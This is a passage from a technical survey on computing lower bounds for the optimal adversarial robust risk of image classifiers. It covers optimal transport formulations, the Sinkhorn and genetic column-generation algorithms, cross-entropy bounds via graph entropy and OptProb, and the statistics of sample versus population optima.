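Here λ(X) is the total mass of λ, and a class fits under λ if its weight in every region is at most the mass of λ there. In the triangle with sides of 1.9, λ has mass 1/6 at the midpoint of each side, for a total of 1/2. With sides of 1.7, it has mass 1/3 at the centre.

They call this a generalized barycenter problem. An ordinary barycenter is a kind of average of several distributions that minimises the total cost of transporting each of them to it. In the generalized version, each class needs to match only part of λ, and a smaller total mass for λ is better.

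The same problem can be written as multimarginal optimal transport, which groups mass from several distributions instead of pairing mass from two. Each group contains at most one example from each class. A group has a cost of 1, regardless of its size, if all its members lie within ε of a common point, and is forbidden otherwise. The adversary minimizes the total cost of grouping all the examples, so it prefers large groups. On a finite dataset, this is the same as the dual linear program. The new formulation is useful because many algorithms exist for optimal transport.

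### Sinkhorn iteration

García Trillos and colleagues used two of these algorithms in 2024. One is the truncated linear program, for which they build larger conflict sets from smaller ones. Three images can conflict only if every pair of them does, so they look for triples only among images that already conflict in pairs. Ten classes of 100 images could form up to 120 million triples, but at small budgets the actual number of conflicting triples is far lower.

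The other is Sinkhorn iteration, which solves a slightly altered problem. It rewards the adversary for spreading mass over many groups, with a parameter η that sets the size of the reward. The mass of a permitted group e then has the form

exp( (Σ_{v in e} g_v − 1) / η ),

where g_v is a price attached to example v. The algorithm starts with all prices at 0 and finds the class whose groups use the wrong amount of its examples by the largest margin. It corrects that class's prices, which disturbs the other classes a little, and repeats until all the errors are small. A final rounding step makes the amounts match exactly.

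Sinkhorn iteration finds a strategy that the adversary could carry out but that is usually not its best, because the reward for spreading changes the algorithm's objective. It therefore gives a lower bound on the optimal risk, and in the experiments this bound was always below the linear program's result. A smaller η narrows the gap but takes more iterations, and values below about 0.01 can cause numerical errors. The guaranteed limit on the number of operations grows as 1/δ², where δ is the permitted error, so ten times the precision can take a hundred times the work. However, the method still worked at budgets where the linear program took too long.

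### Genetic column generation

A linear program with N constraints has an optimal solution with at most N non-zero variables. For 1,000 images, the adversary therefore needs at most 1,000 of the 10²⁰ possible groups, but we have to find the right ones. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) searches for them using a kind of artificial evolution.

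The search starts with every image in its own group, which corresponds to no attack. It then solves the small linear program for the groups found so far and uses those with positive mass as parents. It creates each child by adding an image from a new class to a parent or exchanging one of the parent's images for another. If the child fits inside a ball of radius ε, the search adds it to the groups. After a number of attempts, it solves the program again.

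Every intermediate solution is an attack that the adversary could carry out, so stopping at any time still gives a valid lower bound. The bound never falls as the search continues, but it may get stuck below the optimum. Unlike truncation, the method doesn't exclude large groups in advance.

Penka tested the genetic search on 1,000 points from ten heavily overlapping Gaussian clouds, where an exhaustive search could find the exact optimum. As the budget rose from ε = 0.08 to ε = 0.28, the number of permitted groups grew from about 3,700 to 9.7 million, and the time to list them grew from 0.08 to 107 seconds. The genetic search ran for at most five minutes at each budget and always came within 1% of the optimum.

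He also replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on the squared distance of each move. The algorithm can then use the dual prices to check whether a new group would improve the attack, and discard useless children immediately. This speeds up the search, but the result is for a different adversary, so it is not a bound for the fixed budget.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

With three classes, Dai and colleagues could compute the exact optimum. For 1,000 training images each of the digits 1, 4 and 7, the optimal loss was 0.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, 8.8% at 3 and 40.8% at 4. Leaving out the triples made a visible difference only when the loss was above about 40%.

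They compared these optima with networks trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, the TRADES network's loss was about 0.6 at a budget where the optimum is close to 0, while always answering "ship" would give 0.67. Ordinary PGD training did worse than TRADES. The gap between the trained networks and the optimum was much larger than in the earlier two-class experiments.

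The ten-class experiments used the complete training sets and bounded the optimal loss from below and above. At small budgets, the lower bounds from pairs, triples and sets of four nearly equalled the Caro–Wei upper bound. The upper bound began to rise sharply at an ℓ2 budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, and the optimal loss is much less certain beyond those budgets. Adversarially trained networks had losses far above the upper bound.

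Large conflict sets were common but had almost no effect on the lower bound. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, including the 3 million triples and 10 million sets of four did not change it. If one image in a triple has q = 1, the pair constraints force the other two to have q = 0, so the triple constraint already holds. A triple can affect the bound only if all three images have intermediate values, and at small budgets few images do. At larger budgets many values were close to 1/2, but few of these images belonged to a triple that the adversary could merge.

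García Trillos and colleagues found much the same with 100 images from each of the ten classes. On both datasets, the bounds from pairs and triples were nearly identical when the risk was below 0.3. In a smaller test with four classes of 50 images each, they could also solve the full problem, and pairs alone usually gave the exact answer when the risk was below about 0.3. They argue that larger risks matter less in practice, because an optimal risk of 20% already suggests training with a smaller budget.

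The shape of the risk curve depends on the threat model. Against an ℓ∞ adversary on MNIST, the risk rose steeply within a narrow range of budgets around half the pixel scale, as in the two-class case. García Trillos and García Trillos used 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 and saw the curve rise in steps. They attribute the steps to the ℓ∞ distances between digits, which cluster around a few values.

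The earlier leaderboard comparison for CIFAR-10 also covered MNIST, where the lowest certified losses were 0.27 at an ℓ2 budget of 1.52 and 0.44 at 2.0. Dai and colleagues again give the optimal loss as 0. At 2.0 this is slightly too low, because their computation for the digits 1, 4 and 7 gives a loss of 0.0045 on the full training set. These digits make up nearly a third of the images, so the loss for all ten classes must be at least 0.001, a negligible correction beside the certified loss of 0.44.

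The optimum is so low because images of different classes are far apart. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, so a typical image has no conflicts until the budget reaches 4 or 5. On MNIST, the averages range from 4.3 for the digit 1 to 7.1 for the digit 0, so conflicts begin at roughly half the CIFAR-10 budget.

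Part of the gap between the certified losses and the optimum may be robustness that the classifiers have but nobody could prove. The certified losses are also measured on test images, while the optimum is computed on training images.

### More classes

CIFAR-100 contains small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images per class. Dai and colleagues computed truncated bounds for its whole training set and again found that larger conflict sets did not change the bounds at the budgets they could reach.

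Penka tested larger budgets on a smaller part of the dataset, the 3,000 test images of the first 30 classes. At an ℓ2 budget of 5.4, some conflict sets contained images from 11 classes, and the exhaustive search took about 45 minutes. The genetic search stayed within 1% of the exact optimum up to that budget. At larger budgets it did not converge in the time allowed, so its results are valid lower bounds, but how tight they are is unknown. Penka chose this dataset because he expected truncation, which leaves out large conflict sets, to underestimate the risk substantially. Truncation is therefore safest at small budgets and can miss much of the risk when there are many classes and the budget is large.

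## Bounds on the cross-entropy loss used in training

The optima for threes against sevens and for ten classes are all for the 0-1 loss, but networks are trained on cross-entropy. If an adversarially trained network misses the optimal error rate, training may have failed to minimise the cross-entropy, or it may have minimised the cross-entropy without minimising the error rate. Unlike a bound on the 0-1 loss, a bound on the cross-entropy can help distinguish these explanations, because it applies to the quantity that training lowers.

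The optimal 0-1 loss is also a lower bound on the optimal cross-entropy, since −ln q is never smaller than 1 − q. But this bound is weak when the adversary can make many classes hard to tell apart. If it can make ten equally likely classes indistinguishable, the best classifier gives each label a probability of 1/10. The optimal 0-1 loss is then 0.9, while the optimal cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. A network with a cross-entropy of 2.4 would seem far from optimal compared with the 0.9 bound, even though no classifier could get below 2.30.

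### The same constraints with a logarithm

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, derived the exact optimum for two classes. As before, q_v is the probability of the true label of example v at the worst input the adversary can reach. The limits on these values do not depend on the loss, so only the objective changes:

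min Σ −p_v ln q_v, subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every conflict between u and v.

The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum.

In a small example, three equally likely examples lie on a line, with one of class B at 2 and two of class A at 0 and 4. At ε = 1, the B example conflicts with both A examples. If b is its probability, each A example can have at most 1 − b, and the loss is

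−(2/3) ln(1 − b) − (1/3) ln b.

This is smallest at b = 1/3. The optimal probabilities are therefore 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the optimal cross-entropy is 0.637. The adversary can force this value by moving the A examples to 1 and 3 and the B example to either point with equal probability. Class A then has two-thirds of the weight at each point, so no classifier can do better than assigning probability 2/3 to A.

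The optimal error rate is 1/3, which a classifier achieves by always outputting "A". Its cross-entropy is infinite because it gives the B example a probability of 0. The classifier with the best cross-entropy has an expected 0-1 loss of 4/9 if it samples its label from its predicted probabilities, but only 1/3 if it outputs the more probable label. Bhagoji and colleagues show that, for any two-class problem, the classifier with the best cross-entropy achieves the optimal error rate if it outputs the more probable label and assigns all ties to the same class.

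### Graph entropy

The same optimization problem appeared in information theory decades earlier. Suppose a sender transmits a long sequence of random symbols, and the receiver needs to tell only certain pairs of symbols apart. These pairs form the edges of a graph. As *Entropy and Graphs* (2013) explains, the least information the sender needs per symbol is the graph entropy, which J. Körner defined in 1973. With two classes, the optimal cross-entropy equals the graph entropy of the conflict graph. In the three-point example, the receiver only has to tell B from the two As, which takes 0.637 nats, or 0.918 bits, per symbol.

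Körner and K. Marton found a formula for two-class graphs. It divides the examples into parts, each containing some of class A and some of class B, and gives

optimal cross-entropy = Σ w_i h(x_i), with h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

Here w_i is the share of all the data in part i, and x_i is the fraction of that part in class A. Within a part, the adversary does as much damage as if every A example conflicted with every B example. *Sorting under Partial Information (without the Ellipsoid Algorithm)* (2009) describes how to find the parts when all examples have equal weight. The method repeatedly chooses the set of A examples that is largest relative to the set of B examples it conflicts with, then removes both sets.

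The parts also determine the optimal error rate. In each part the best hard classifier gives up the smaller class, so R*(ε) = Σ w_i min(x_i, 1 − x_i). Comparing the two sums shows how closely the optima are tied together when there are two classes:

1.39 R*(ε) ≤ optimal cross-entropy ≤ h(R*(ε)).

The factor 1.39 is 2 ln 2. The lower end applies when every part is either free of conflicts or evenly split between the classes, and the upper end applies when all parts are equally lopsided, as in the three-point example.

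### Gaussian classes

The convex program needs a finite set of examples, but Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case of two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and the same covariance Σ. The adversary's best shift z* is the same as for the 0-1 loss. The best soft classifier gives the positive class the probability

f₊(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀx + c))), with w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ − z*),

where c is the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities. (The main text of the paper has a sign error in this formula, but the appendix has it right.)

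As in the 0-1 case, the best attack on this classifier has the same effect as shifting each class by z*, so the classifier's robust loss equals the best possible loss on the shifted classes. When the classes are equally likely, this loss is

E[ ln(1 + exp(−T)) ], with T distributed as N(2α*², 4α*²),

where α* is the distance of the shifted means from the origin, as defined earlier. For the earlier example with μ = (2, 0.5), Σ = I and an ℓ∞ adversary, the optima are:

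| Budget ε | Optimal error rate | Optimal cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.356 |
| 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

At small budgets, the optimal error rate is a loose lower bound on the optimal cross-entropy because it is well under half as large.

### A faster algorithm

A general-purpose convex solver takes 13 hours on the full training set for two CIFAR-10 classes, according to the conference poster by Bhagoji and colleagues. Their algorithm, OptProb, replaces the convex program with a series of linear programs.

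Two copies of the three-point example, with the class labels swapped in the second, show how this works. One copy has a B example between two As, and the other has an A example between two Bs. We add a conflict between the two middle examples and give all six examples a weight of 1/6.

1. OptProb first guesses that every example should get a probability equal to the frequency of its class, here 1/2.
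2. It gives each example a score of p_v/q_v, the rate at which the loss falls as q_v rises. Then it looks for the set of examples with the highest total score in which no two conflict. Here this set consists of the four outer examples, with a total of 4/3. Each complete class scores only 1.
3. The probabilities in this set are too low, and those outside it are too high. OptProb therefore splits the data into two parts. One holds the A examples from the set and the B examples outside it, and the other holds the rest. These parts are the original two copies.
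4. It repeats the process in each part, starting from the class frequencies there. These are now 2/3 for the outer examples and 1/3 for the middle one. No conflict-free set scores higher than a complete class, so the algorithm stops.

The optimal loss is 0.637 again. The added conflict makes no difference, since the probabilities of the two middle examples add up to only 2/3.

Finding the highest-scoring conflict-free set is a maximum-flow problem, where the goal is to send as much as possible through a network of pipes with limited capacities. By a weighted version of König's theorem, the maximum flow equals the total score of the examples left out of the set. When the algorithm stops, the flow also gives the adversary a strategy that forces the same loss, which proves that the probabilities are optimal.

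In the worst case, each split removes only one example, so there can be as many steps as examples. In practice, OptProb solved the image problems in tens of seconds and was up to 3,000 times faster than the general solver. On CIFAR-10, the general solver exceeded its limit of 10,000 seconds at every budget above 5.6.

### Results on images

Bhagoji and colleagues again used classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, this time with 5,000 training images per class and an ℓ2 adversary. The optimal cross-entropy loss stayed at zero up to a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. Beyond that it rose towards ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the loss of a classifier that gives both classes probability 1/2 on every input. Two other class pairs (1 and 9, 2 and 8) gave different values but the same pattern.

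They compared these optima with the losses of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, using AutoAttack to alter the images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ordinary adversarial training came close to the optimal cross-entropy on the training images. TRADES did worse, although it had done better in earlier comparisons at smaller budgets.

The researchers also tried training on soft labels, which replace the usual target probability of 1 for the true class with the optimal probability q_v that OptProb has already computed. But at large budgets, q_v can be below 1/2. In the three-point example, the soft label for the B example would give class A the higher probability. They therefore clipped the labels, setting a minimum for the probability of the true class.

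The table gives the cross-entropy on attacked Fashion-MNIST images. (The caption in the paper calls these figures accuracies, but they are losses.)

| Budget and images | Ordinary labels | Clipped soft labels | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 4.6, training images | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.305 |
| ε = 4.6, test images | 0.348 | 0.331 | – |
| ε = 5.0, training images | 0.451 | 0.419 | 0.401 |
| ε = 5.0, test images | 0.451 | 0.420 | – |

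Soft labels removed about half the gap on the training images at ε = 4.6 and almost two-thirds of it at ε = 5.0. The test losses fell by similar amounts. On MNIST, soft labels also lowered the error rate at a range of budgets.

These gaps are small enough for weaknesses in the attack to matter. On the same task at ε = 5.0, a larger network, ResNet-50, had a training loss of 0.387, below the optimum of 0.401. No classifier can beat the optimum on the same images, so AutoAttack probably missed some of the most damaging changes. It searches for inputs that the network misclassifies, which are not necessarily those with the highest cross-entropy. If it understated the other losses by a similar amount, the remaining gap of 0.018 with soft labels would be nearly twice as large.

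A larger network did not always lower the training loss. ResNet-101 had a loss of 0.422, better than the 0.451 of ResNet-18 but worse than ResNet-50. None of more than 15 alternative activation functions, the non-linear step in each unit, clearly improved on ReLU, and some prevented training from working. On MNIST at ε = 3.0, where the optimum is close to zero, the training loss was 0.106 with ReLU and 13.0 with tanh, compared with 0.693 for predicting a probability of 1/2 for every input.

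On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.0, the training loss fell to its optimum of zero, but the test loss was about 1 and the accuracy on attacked test images was just above 50%. At ε = 2.0 that accuracy was below 50%. Bhagoji and colleagues describe these networks as very far from the optimal loss of zero. But that optimum is for the training images, and training at ε = 1.0 reached it, so the high test loss there is a failure to generalise to new images.

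### How much the surrogate loss explains

The 2019 experiments found a large gap between the error rates of trained networks and the optimal error rate. If the use of cross-entropy as a surrogate loss were the only cause, the networks would reach the optimal cross-entropy and fall short only in error rate. The networks fell short in both, so Bhagoji and colleagues rule out the surrogate loss as the only cause. They still think it contributes, because the gap was much larger for the error rate than for the cross-entropy.

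The three-point example shows that a classifier can have close to the optimal cross-entropy and still have an error rate far above the optimum. A classifier that gives class A a probability of 0.49 and class B 0.51 at every input has a cross-entropy of 0.70, only 0.06 above the optimum. But if it outputs the more probable label, its error rate is 2/3, twice the optimum. The same classifier minimizes both losses here, but a network whose training stops slightly above the minimum cross-entropy can have probabilities on the wrong side of 1/2 for many examples. This is most likely at large budgets, where many optimal probabilities are close to 1/2.

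The optimal cross-entropy loss also bounds the optimal error rate. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 5.0, the optimal loss is 0.401, so the inequality for two classes puts the optimal error rate between about 14% and 29%.

### Many classes and other losses

OptProb depends on there being only two classes. García Trillos and García Trillos extended the theory in 2025 to any number of classes and to any loss that is convex in the classifier's output. Their dual problem sets a ceiling t_v on the worst-case loss of each example v and makes the average ceiling as low as possible:

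min Σ p_v t_v, subject to Σ_{v in e} m_v t_v ≥ L(m) for every conflict set e and all proportions m.

Here L(m) is the lowest expected loss at an input where the labels occur in proportions m. The adversary can move the members of a conflict set to the same input in any proportions, so the average of their ceilings must be at least L(m). The theorem shows that no other constraints are needed. It also covers an adversary who incurs a penalty for each move according to its distance, in which case the penalty for the moves is subtracted from the right-hand side.

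For cross-entropy, L(m) is the entropy −Σ m_v ln m_v. The constraint then holds for all proportions exactly when the values of exp(−t_v) in the conflict set add up to at most 1. Writing q_v for exp(−t_v) gives

max Σ p_v ln q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every conflict set e.

The cross-entropy bound uses the same conflict hypergraph constraints as the 0-1 case, but its objective contains a logarithm. When three equally likely examples conflict only in pairs, each gets a probability of 1/2 and the optimal cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. When the adversary can merge all three, each gets 1/3 and the optimal loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.099. Leaving out conflict sets with more than m members still gives a valid lower bound, but it cannot exceed ln m.

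Optimization researchers call this kind of problem fair packing. It divides limited resources among several parties, each of whom gains less from an extra unit the more they already have. In classification, the parties are the examples, and those in each conflict set share a total probability of 1. The 0-1 loss depends only on the weighted total of these probabilities, so the best division may give some examples a probability of 0. The cross-entropy loss of such a division is infinite because it uses the negative logarithm of each example's probability.

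A parameter α ≥ 0 controls how strongly the objective favours an even division. The α-logarithmic loss is

ℓ_α(q) = (1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

It equals the 0-1 loss at α = 0 and approaches cross-entropy as α approaches 1. In the example with a B between two As, the optimal probabilities become more even as α grows:

| α | Probability for each A | Probability for B | Optimal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
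| 0 (0-1 loss) | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.509 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.943 |

For any q between 0 and 1, the loss ℓ_α(q) never decreases as α grows, so the optimum for one value of α is a lower bound on the optimum for every larger value. The 0-1 optimum is therefore a valid but loose lower bound on the optimal cross-entropy, and an intermediate α gives a tighter one. For four equally likely classes that the adversary can merge completely, the optimum is 0.75 for 0-1 loss, 1.17 for α = 0.75, and 1.39 for cross-entropy.

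The solution also gives an explicit classifier. For cross-entropy and a fixed budget, let s_i(x′) be the largest q_v among the examples of class i that the adversary can move to x′. The optimal classifier gives class i the probability

f_i(x′) = s_i(x′) / Σ_j s_j(x′).

This applies wherever at least one example can reach x′. The classifier's answers elsewhere do not affect the loss, so the optimal classifier is not unique. García Trillos and García Trillos also derive an explicit classifier for the quadratic loss, which depends on the probabilities of the wrong labels as well as the right one.

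They restate the problem from the adversary's side as another generalized barycenter problem. The mass λ had to cover every altered class completely under the 0-1 loss, but under cross-entropy it may fall short, with a penalty given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For any given attack, the best λ is the sum of the altered classes, and the value of the problem is then the entropy of the label given the altered input. The best adversary therefore moves the data so that the inputs carry as little information about the labels as possible.

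### Experiments with the general bounds

The numerical tests of the 2025 theory are much smaller than those with OptProb. García Trillos and García Trillos first drew 20 points from each of three Gaussian classes in the plane and solved the fair-packing problem with a general convex solver. As the budget grew, the optimal loss rose to the value for completely merged classes, which is 2/3 for the 0-1 loss and ln 3 for cross-entropy. At ε = 1, the optimal classifiers for the two losses differed by more than 0.1 only near the boundaries between classes, where the cross-entropy classifier seemed to favour each point's own label more strongly.

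The solver ran faster when it started from a slightly altered version of the solution for a smaller α. This helps most with cross-entropy, because its solutions contain no zeros to simplify the computation.

They then solved the problem for the earlier MNIST sample of 50 images from each of four digits, with α set to 0, 0.75 and 1 and conflict sets limited to two or three images. As with the 0-1 loss, allowing sets of three made little difference at small budgets. Against an ℓ∞ adversary with a large budget, the solver did not converge for cross-entropy within its iteration limit. The bound for α = 0.75 was still available, and it is a tighter lower bound on the cross-entropy than the 0-1 optimum. These results demonstrate the method, but they cover only 200 images, compared with 10,000 in the two-class experiments, and do not yet provide a benchmark for networks trained on all ten digits.

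## From a training set to the population

The optima computed so far for images are exact only for the images used in the calculation. A deployed network must classify new images, so we also need the population optimum, the lowest robust risk any classifier can reach on the distribution the images came from. The sample optimum can be a very poor estimate of it.

Suppose someone labels inputs from a continuous distribution by tossing a coin. Both classes then have the same distribution, and the Bayes error is 1/2. But in a finite sample no two inputs coincide, so a lookup table gets every example right. The optimal error on the sample at ε = 0 is therefore 0, however many examples we collect.

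In high dimensions, the sample optimum can be far below the population optimum even at large budgets. If images of pure noise, each with 3,072 pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, are labeled by coin toss, the population optimum is 1/2 at every budget. Two such images are almost always about 22.6 apart in ℓ2 distance, and with 1,000 images per class the closest pair with different labels is still about 21.4 apart. The sample optimum is therefore 0 up to a budget of about 10.7, half that distance. For cats and horses from CIFAR-10, it stayed at 0 only up to about 4, so the sample optimum alone would make random noise look easier to classify robustly than the animals.

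### Two facts about the sample optimum

Write R*_n(ε) for the optimum on n examples drawn independently from the population. Its error has a known direction. For any fixed classifier f, the sample optimum is at most the robust risk of f on the sample, because it is the minimum over all classifiers. Taking the average over all possible samples gives E[R*_n(ε)] ≤ R_ε(f). This holds for every f, including the best one, so

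E[R*_n(ε)] ≤ R*(ε).

The argument works for any minimum of an average. *Non-indexability of the Stochastic Appointment Scheduling Problem* (2017) uses it for timetables, where the planner minimises the average cost over a sample of possible days. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) explains intuitively that the sample problem's answer is biased towards optimism because its solution guards only against the outcomes in the sample.

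The expected sample optimum also never falls as n grows. Take n + 1 examples and let f be the best classifier for all of them. Leave out each example in turn to get n + 1 smaller samples. Every example appears in exactly n of these, so the average risk of f over the smaller samples equals its risk on the full one. On each smaller sample, f does no better than that sample's own optimum. The optimum on n + 1 examples is therefore at least the average of the optima on the smaller samples, and so

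E[R*_n(ε)] ≤ E[R*_{n+1}(ε)] ≤ R*(ε).

The coin-toss example shows that the sample optimum need not approach the population optimum when ε = 0. With a positive budget it does better. Suppose we can pair the sample with the population so that, for all but a share δ of the mass, the paired points have the same label and lie within a distance s of each other. An adversary facing the sample can spend s of its budget on imitating the population and the rest on the best attack there. Hence

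R*_n(ε) ≥ R*(ε − s) − δ.

In a fixed dimension, both s and δ shrink to zero as the sample grows. At ε = 0 the adversary cannot perturb the inputs, so it cannot carry out the imitation. In the noise example s would have to be about 22, so the inequality gives no useful bound at any perturbation budget of interest.

### What follows from a positive bound and from a zero

A positive sample optimum gives a lower bound for the population once we allow for luck in the draw. Let f be the best classifier for the population. The sample optimum is at most the average loss of f on the sample, which is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R*(ε). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, such an average exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). With 95% confidence, therefore,

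R*(ε) ≥ R*_n(ε) − √(1.5/n).

For example, Dai and colleagues found an optimal loss of 8.8% for 3,000 images of the digits 1, 4 and 7 at an ℓ2 budget of 3. The margin for 3,000 images is 2.2 points, regardless of the number of pixels. If the images are a random sample, no classifier can have a robust risk below about 6.6% on new digits of these three kinds.

*Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) describes another common method, which solves the problem on several separate batches of data and uses the spread of the results to set a confidence limit. For a minimum, the lower limit is the average of the batch optima minus a multiple of its standard error. Splitting a fixed set of images into batches loosens this limit, because each batch is smaller than the whole set and so has a lower optimum on average.

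A sample optimum of 0 is compatible with any population optimum, even 1/2. Dai and colleagues computed a sample optimum of 0 for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2.0, which means that no two training images of different classes are in conflict. It does not show that some classifier would be robust on new images. Bhagoji and colleagues give the same warning about the zeros they computed.

The distinction also affects how we judge trained networks. Comparing a network's training loss with the optimum on the same training images is fair, because the optimum bounds the loss of every network on those images. Comparing its test loss with the training-set optimum mixes two things:

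test loss − training optimum = (test loss − training loss) + (training loss − training optimum).

Only the last bracket measures how far training fell short of what was possible on the training data. For example, the MNIST network that Bhagoji and colleagues trained at ε = 3.0 had a training loss of 0.106, where the optimum was close to zero. Its loss on attacked test images was 0.236, so more than half of the apparent gap came from the increase in loss between training and test images. Part of that increase may be unavoidable, because the population optimum may be above zero.

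We could instead compute the optimum on the test images and compare the test loss with it. This is also a fair comparison, but these test sets have only about 1,000 images per class, so their optimum is probably further below the population value.

### A test where the answer is known

The Gaussian model allows a direct check because its population optimum has a formula. Bhagoji and colleagues used two Gaussian classes with 100 features and opposite means. Each feature's variance was drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its mean was proportional to that variance. They computed the population cross-entropy optimum from the formula, then drew samples of various sizes and ran OptProb on each.

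The sample optimum fell well below the population optimum. At small budgets the samples contained no conflicts, although the two distributions overlapped. With two features instead of 100, the optima were close. The researchers concluded that the gap grows with the dimension and that sample bounds need particular care when there are few examples.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 features and each coordinate of the mean is 0.2 times the variance of its feature. An ℓ2 adversary can then make the two distributions coincide with a budget of about 1.15. At that budget and above, the population optimum is ln 2, the worst possible value. But two sampled points from opposite classes are typically about 10 apart, because small differences across the features add up. Even the closest pair among 1,000 examples per class is more than 6 apart. Between budgets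 of 1.15 and 3, the sample optimum is therefore 0 while the population optimum is ln 2.

### Subsampling the image datasets

Nobody knows the population optimum for photographs, but we can see how the sample optimum changes as the sample grows. Bhagoji and colleagues repeated their two-class calculation on subsets of each of the three image datasets. The bound rose with the number of images in every case, as the theory predicts. They found the same trend for two other pairs of classes.

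The share of image pairs in conflict hardly changed with sample size, and a small subset was enough to estimate it accurately. The optimum does change with sample size, because it depends on how many conflicts each image has. Suppose one pair in 5,000 is in conflict. With 500 images per class, an image has 0.1 conflicts on average, so most images have none. With 5,000 per class, an image has one conflict on average, and the adversary can match far more of the images.

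CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so the experiment cannot show where the rise would end. But the subsets show that the computed curves depend on the amount of data as well as on the classes. With more images, the optimum would probably start to rise at a lower budget.

### Central limit theorems for the optimal risk

A central limit theorem describes the whole distribution of the error in a large sample, not just a one-sided margin. In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved two such theorems for the optimal robust risk. The theorems cover the 0-1 loss and classifiers of any form, but not the usual fixed budget.

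Under a fixed budget, the optimal risk can jump when the data change only slightly. Kim and Kwon place three equally likely examples from three classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and give the adversary an ℓ1 budget of 1. The adversary can move all three to the origin, so the optimal risk is 2/3. If the third example moves any distance to the left, it no longer conflicts with the others, and the optimal risk drops to 1/3.

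They therefore replace the budget with a penalty. The adversary maximises the loss minus this penalty, which for an input moved a distance s could be, for example, (s/ε)^p with p > 1. As p grows, this approaches the fixed budget. Moving an input further than ε incurs a penalty greater than 1, the most the adversary could gain, so the adversary never does it. The penalised adversary is therefore weaker than one that can move each input by up to ε without penalty, and the penalised optimum is a valid lower bound on R*(ε).

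In the first theorem, the sample optimum is approximately normal around its own expected value, with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of a quantity g across examples. For each example, g is the lowest sum of the true label's probability and the charge that the adversary can achieve against the best classifier. Since g lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so with 10,000 examples the standard deviation is at most about 0.005.

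The theorem needs g to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove this for two classes with densities and connected supports, provided that the best attack leaves some of the data unpaired with the other class. With three or more classes, they have to assume it. Without uniqueness, the estimation errors may not be normal. For example, suppose the adversary can merge two equally likely classes completely and without penalty. The best classifier on the sample always predicts the more common label, so the sample optimum is the share of the less common one. This share never exceeds 1/2, which is the population value, so the sample optimum never overestimates it.

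The first theorem is centred on the expected sample optimum, so it measures the sampling noise but not the bias. The second is centred on a population value, but for a smoothed problem in which random noise from a fixed distribution is added to every input, in both the sample and the population. The added noise spreads each sample point into a cloud and fills the gaps between points. If the density of this noise is smooth enough for the dimension, the data do not have very heavy tails, and g is again unique, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

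However, smoothing changes what the result bounds, as it did when Pydi and Jog added noise to images. Averaging a classifier's outputs over the noise gives a classifier for clean inputs whose robust risk is no higher than the original's on noisy inputs. The lowest achievable robust risk is therefore at least as high with smoothing as without it, so a confidence interval for the smoothed value does not give a lower bound for clean images.

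Kim and Kwon also take the classifier that is optimal on the sample and bound its excess robust risk on the population. The excess is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance W₁ between the sample and the population. In three or more dimensions, their bound on the expected excess shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. The same argument limits the bias of the sample optimum. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, its dimension replaces d, which could help with images. But even on a 20-dimensional surface, halving the bound would take about a million times as many examples.

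### What n examples allow

The n^(−1/d) bound is a guarantee for one method, and another method might do better. A minimax rate describes the lowest worst-case risk that any method can achieve over a stated family of distributions. It is established by an upper and a lower bound that agree up to constants. The upper bound comes from a method that achieves the rate on every distribution in the family, and the lower bound shows that every method does at least this badly on some distribution in the family.

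Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derived such a rate for two classes and an ℓ2 adversary. The inputs fill the unit cube, with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere. The probability of the first label varies smoothly with the input, with a smoothness exponent β. For β ≤ 1, moving a distance s changes the probability by at most a constant times s^β. A second exponent, α, describes how rare ambiguous inputs are: the share of inputs whose label probability is within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α. If αβ < 1, the lowest guaranteed excess over the Bayes error is of order

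n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

If αβ > 1, the second term is ε. If αβ = 1, it is also ε, with an extra logarithmic factor when β > 1.

More data reduces only the first term. Zhang and colleagues prove that the second term remains even when the learner knows the distribution, so it gives the worst-case size of R*(ε) − R*(0). They also allow the smoothness to differ between features. The first term then depends on the harmonic mean of the features' smoothness, while the second depends only on the least smooth feature.

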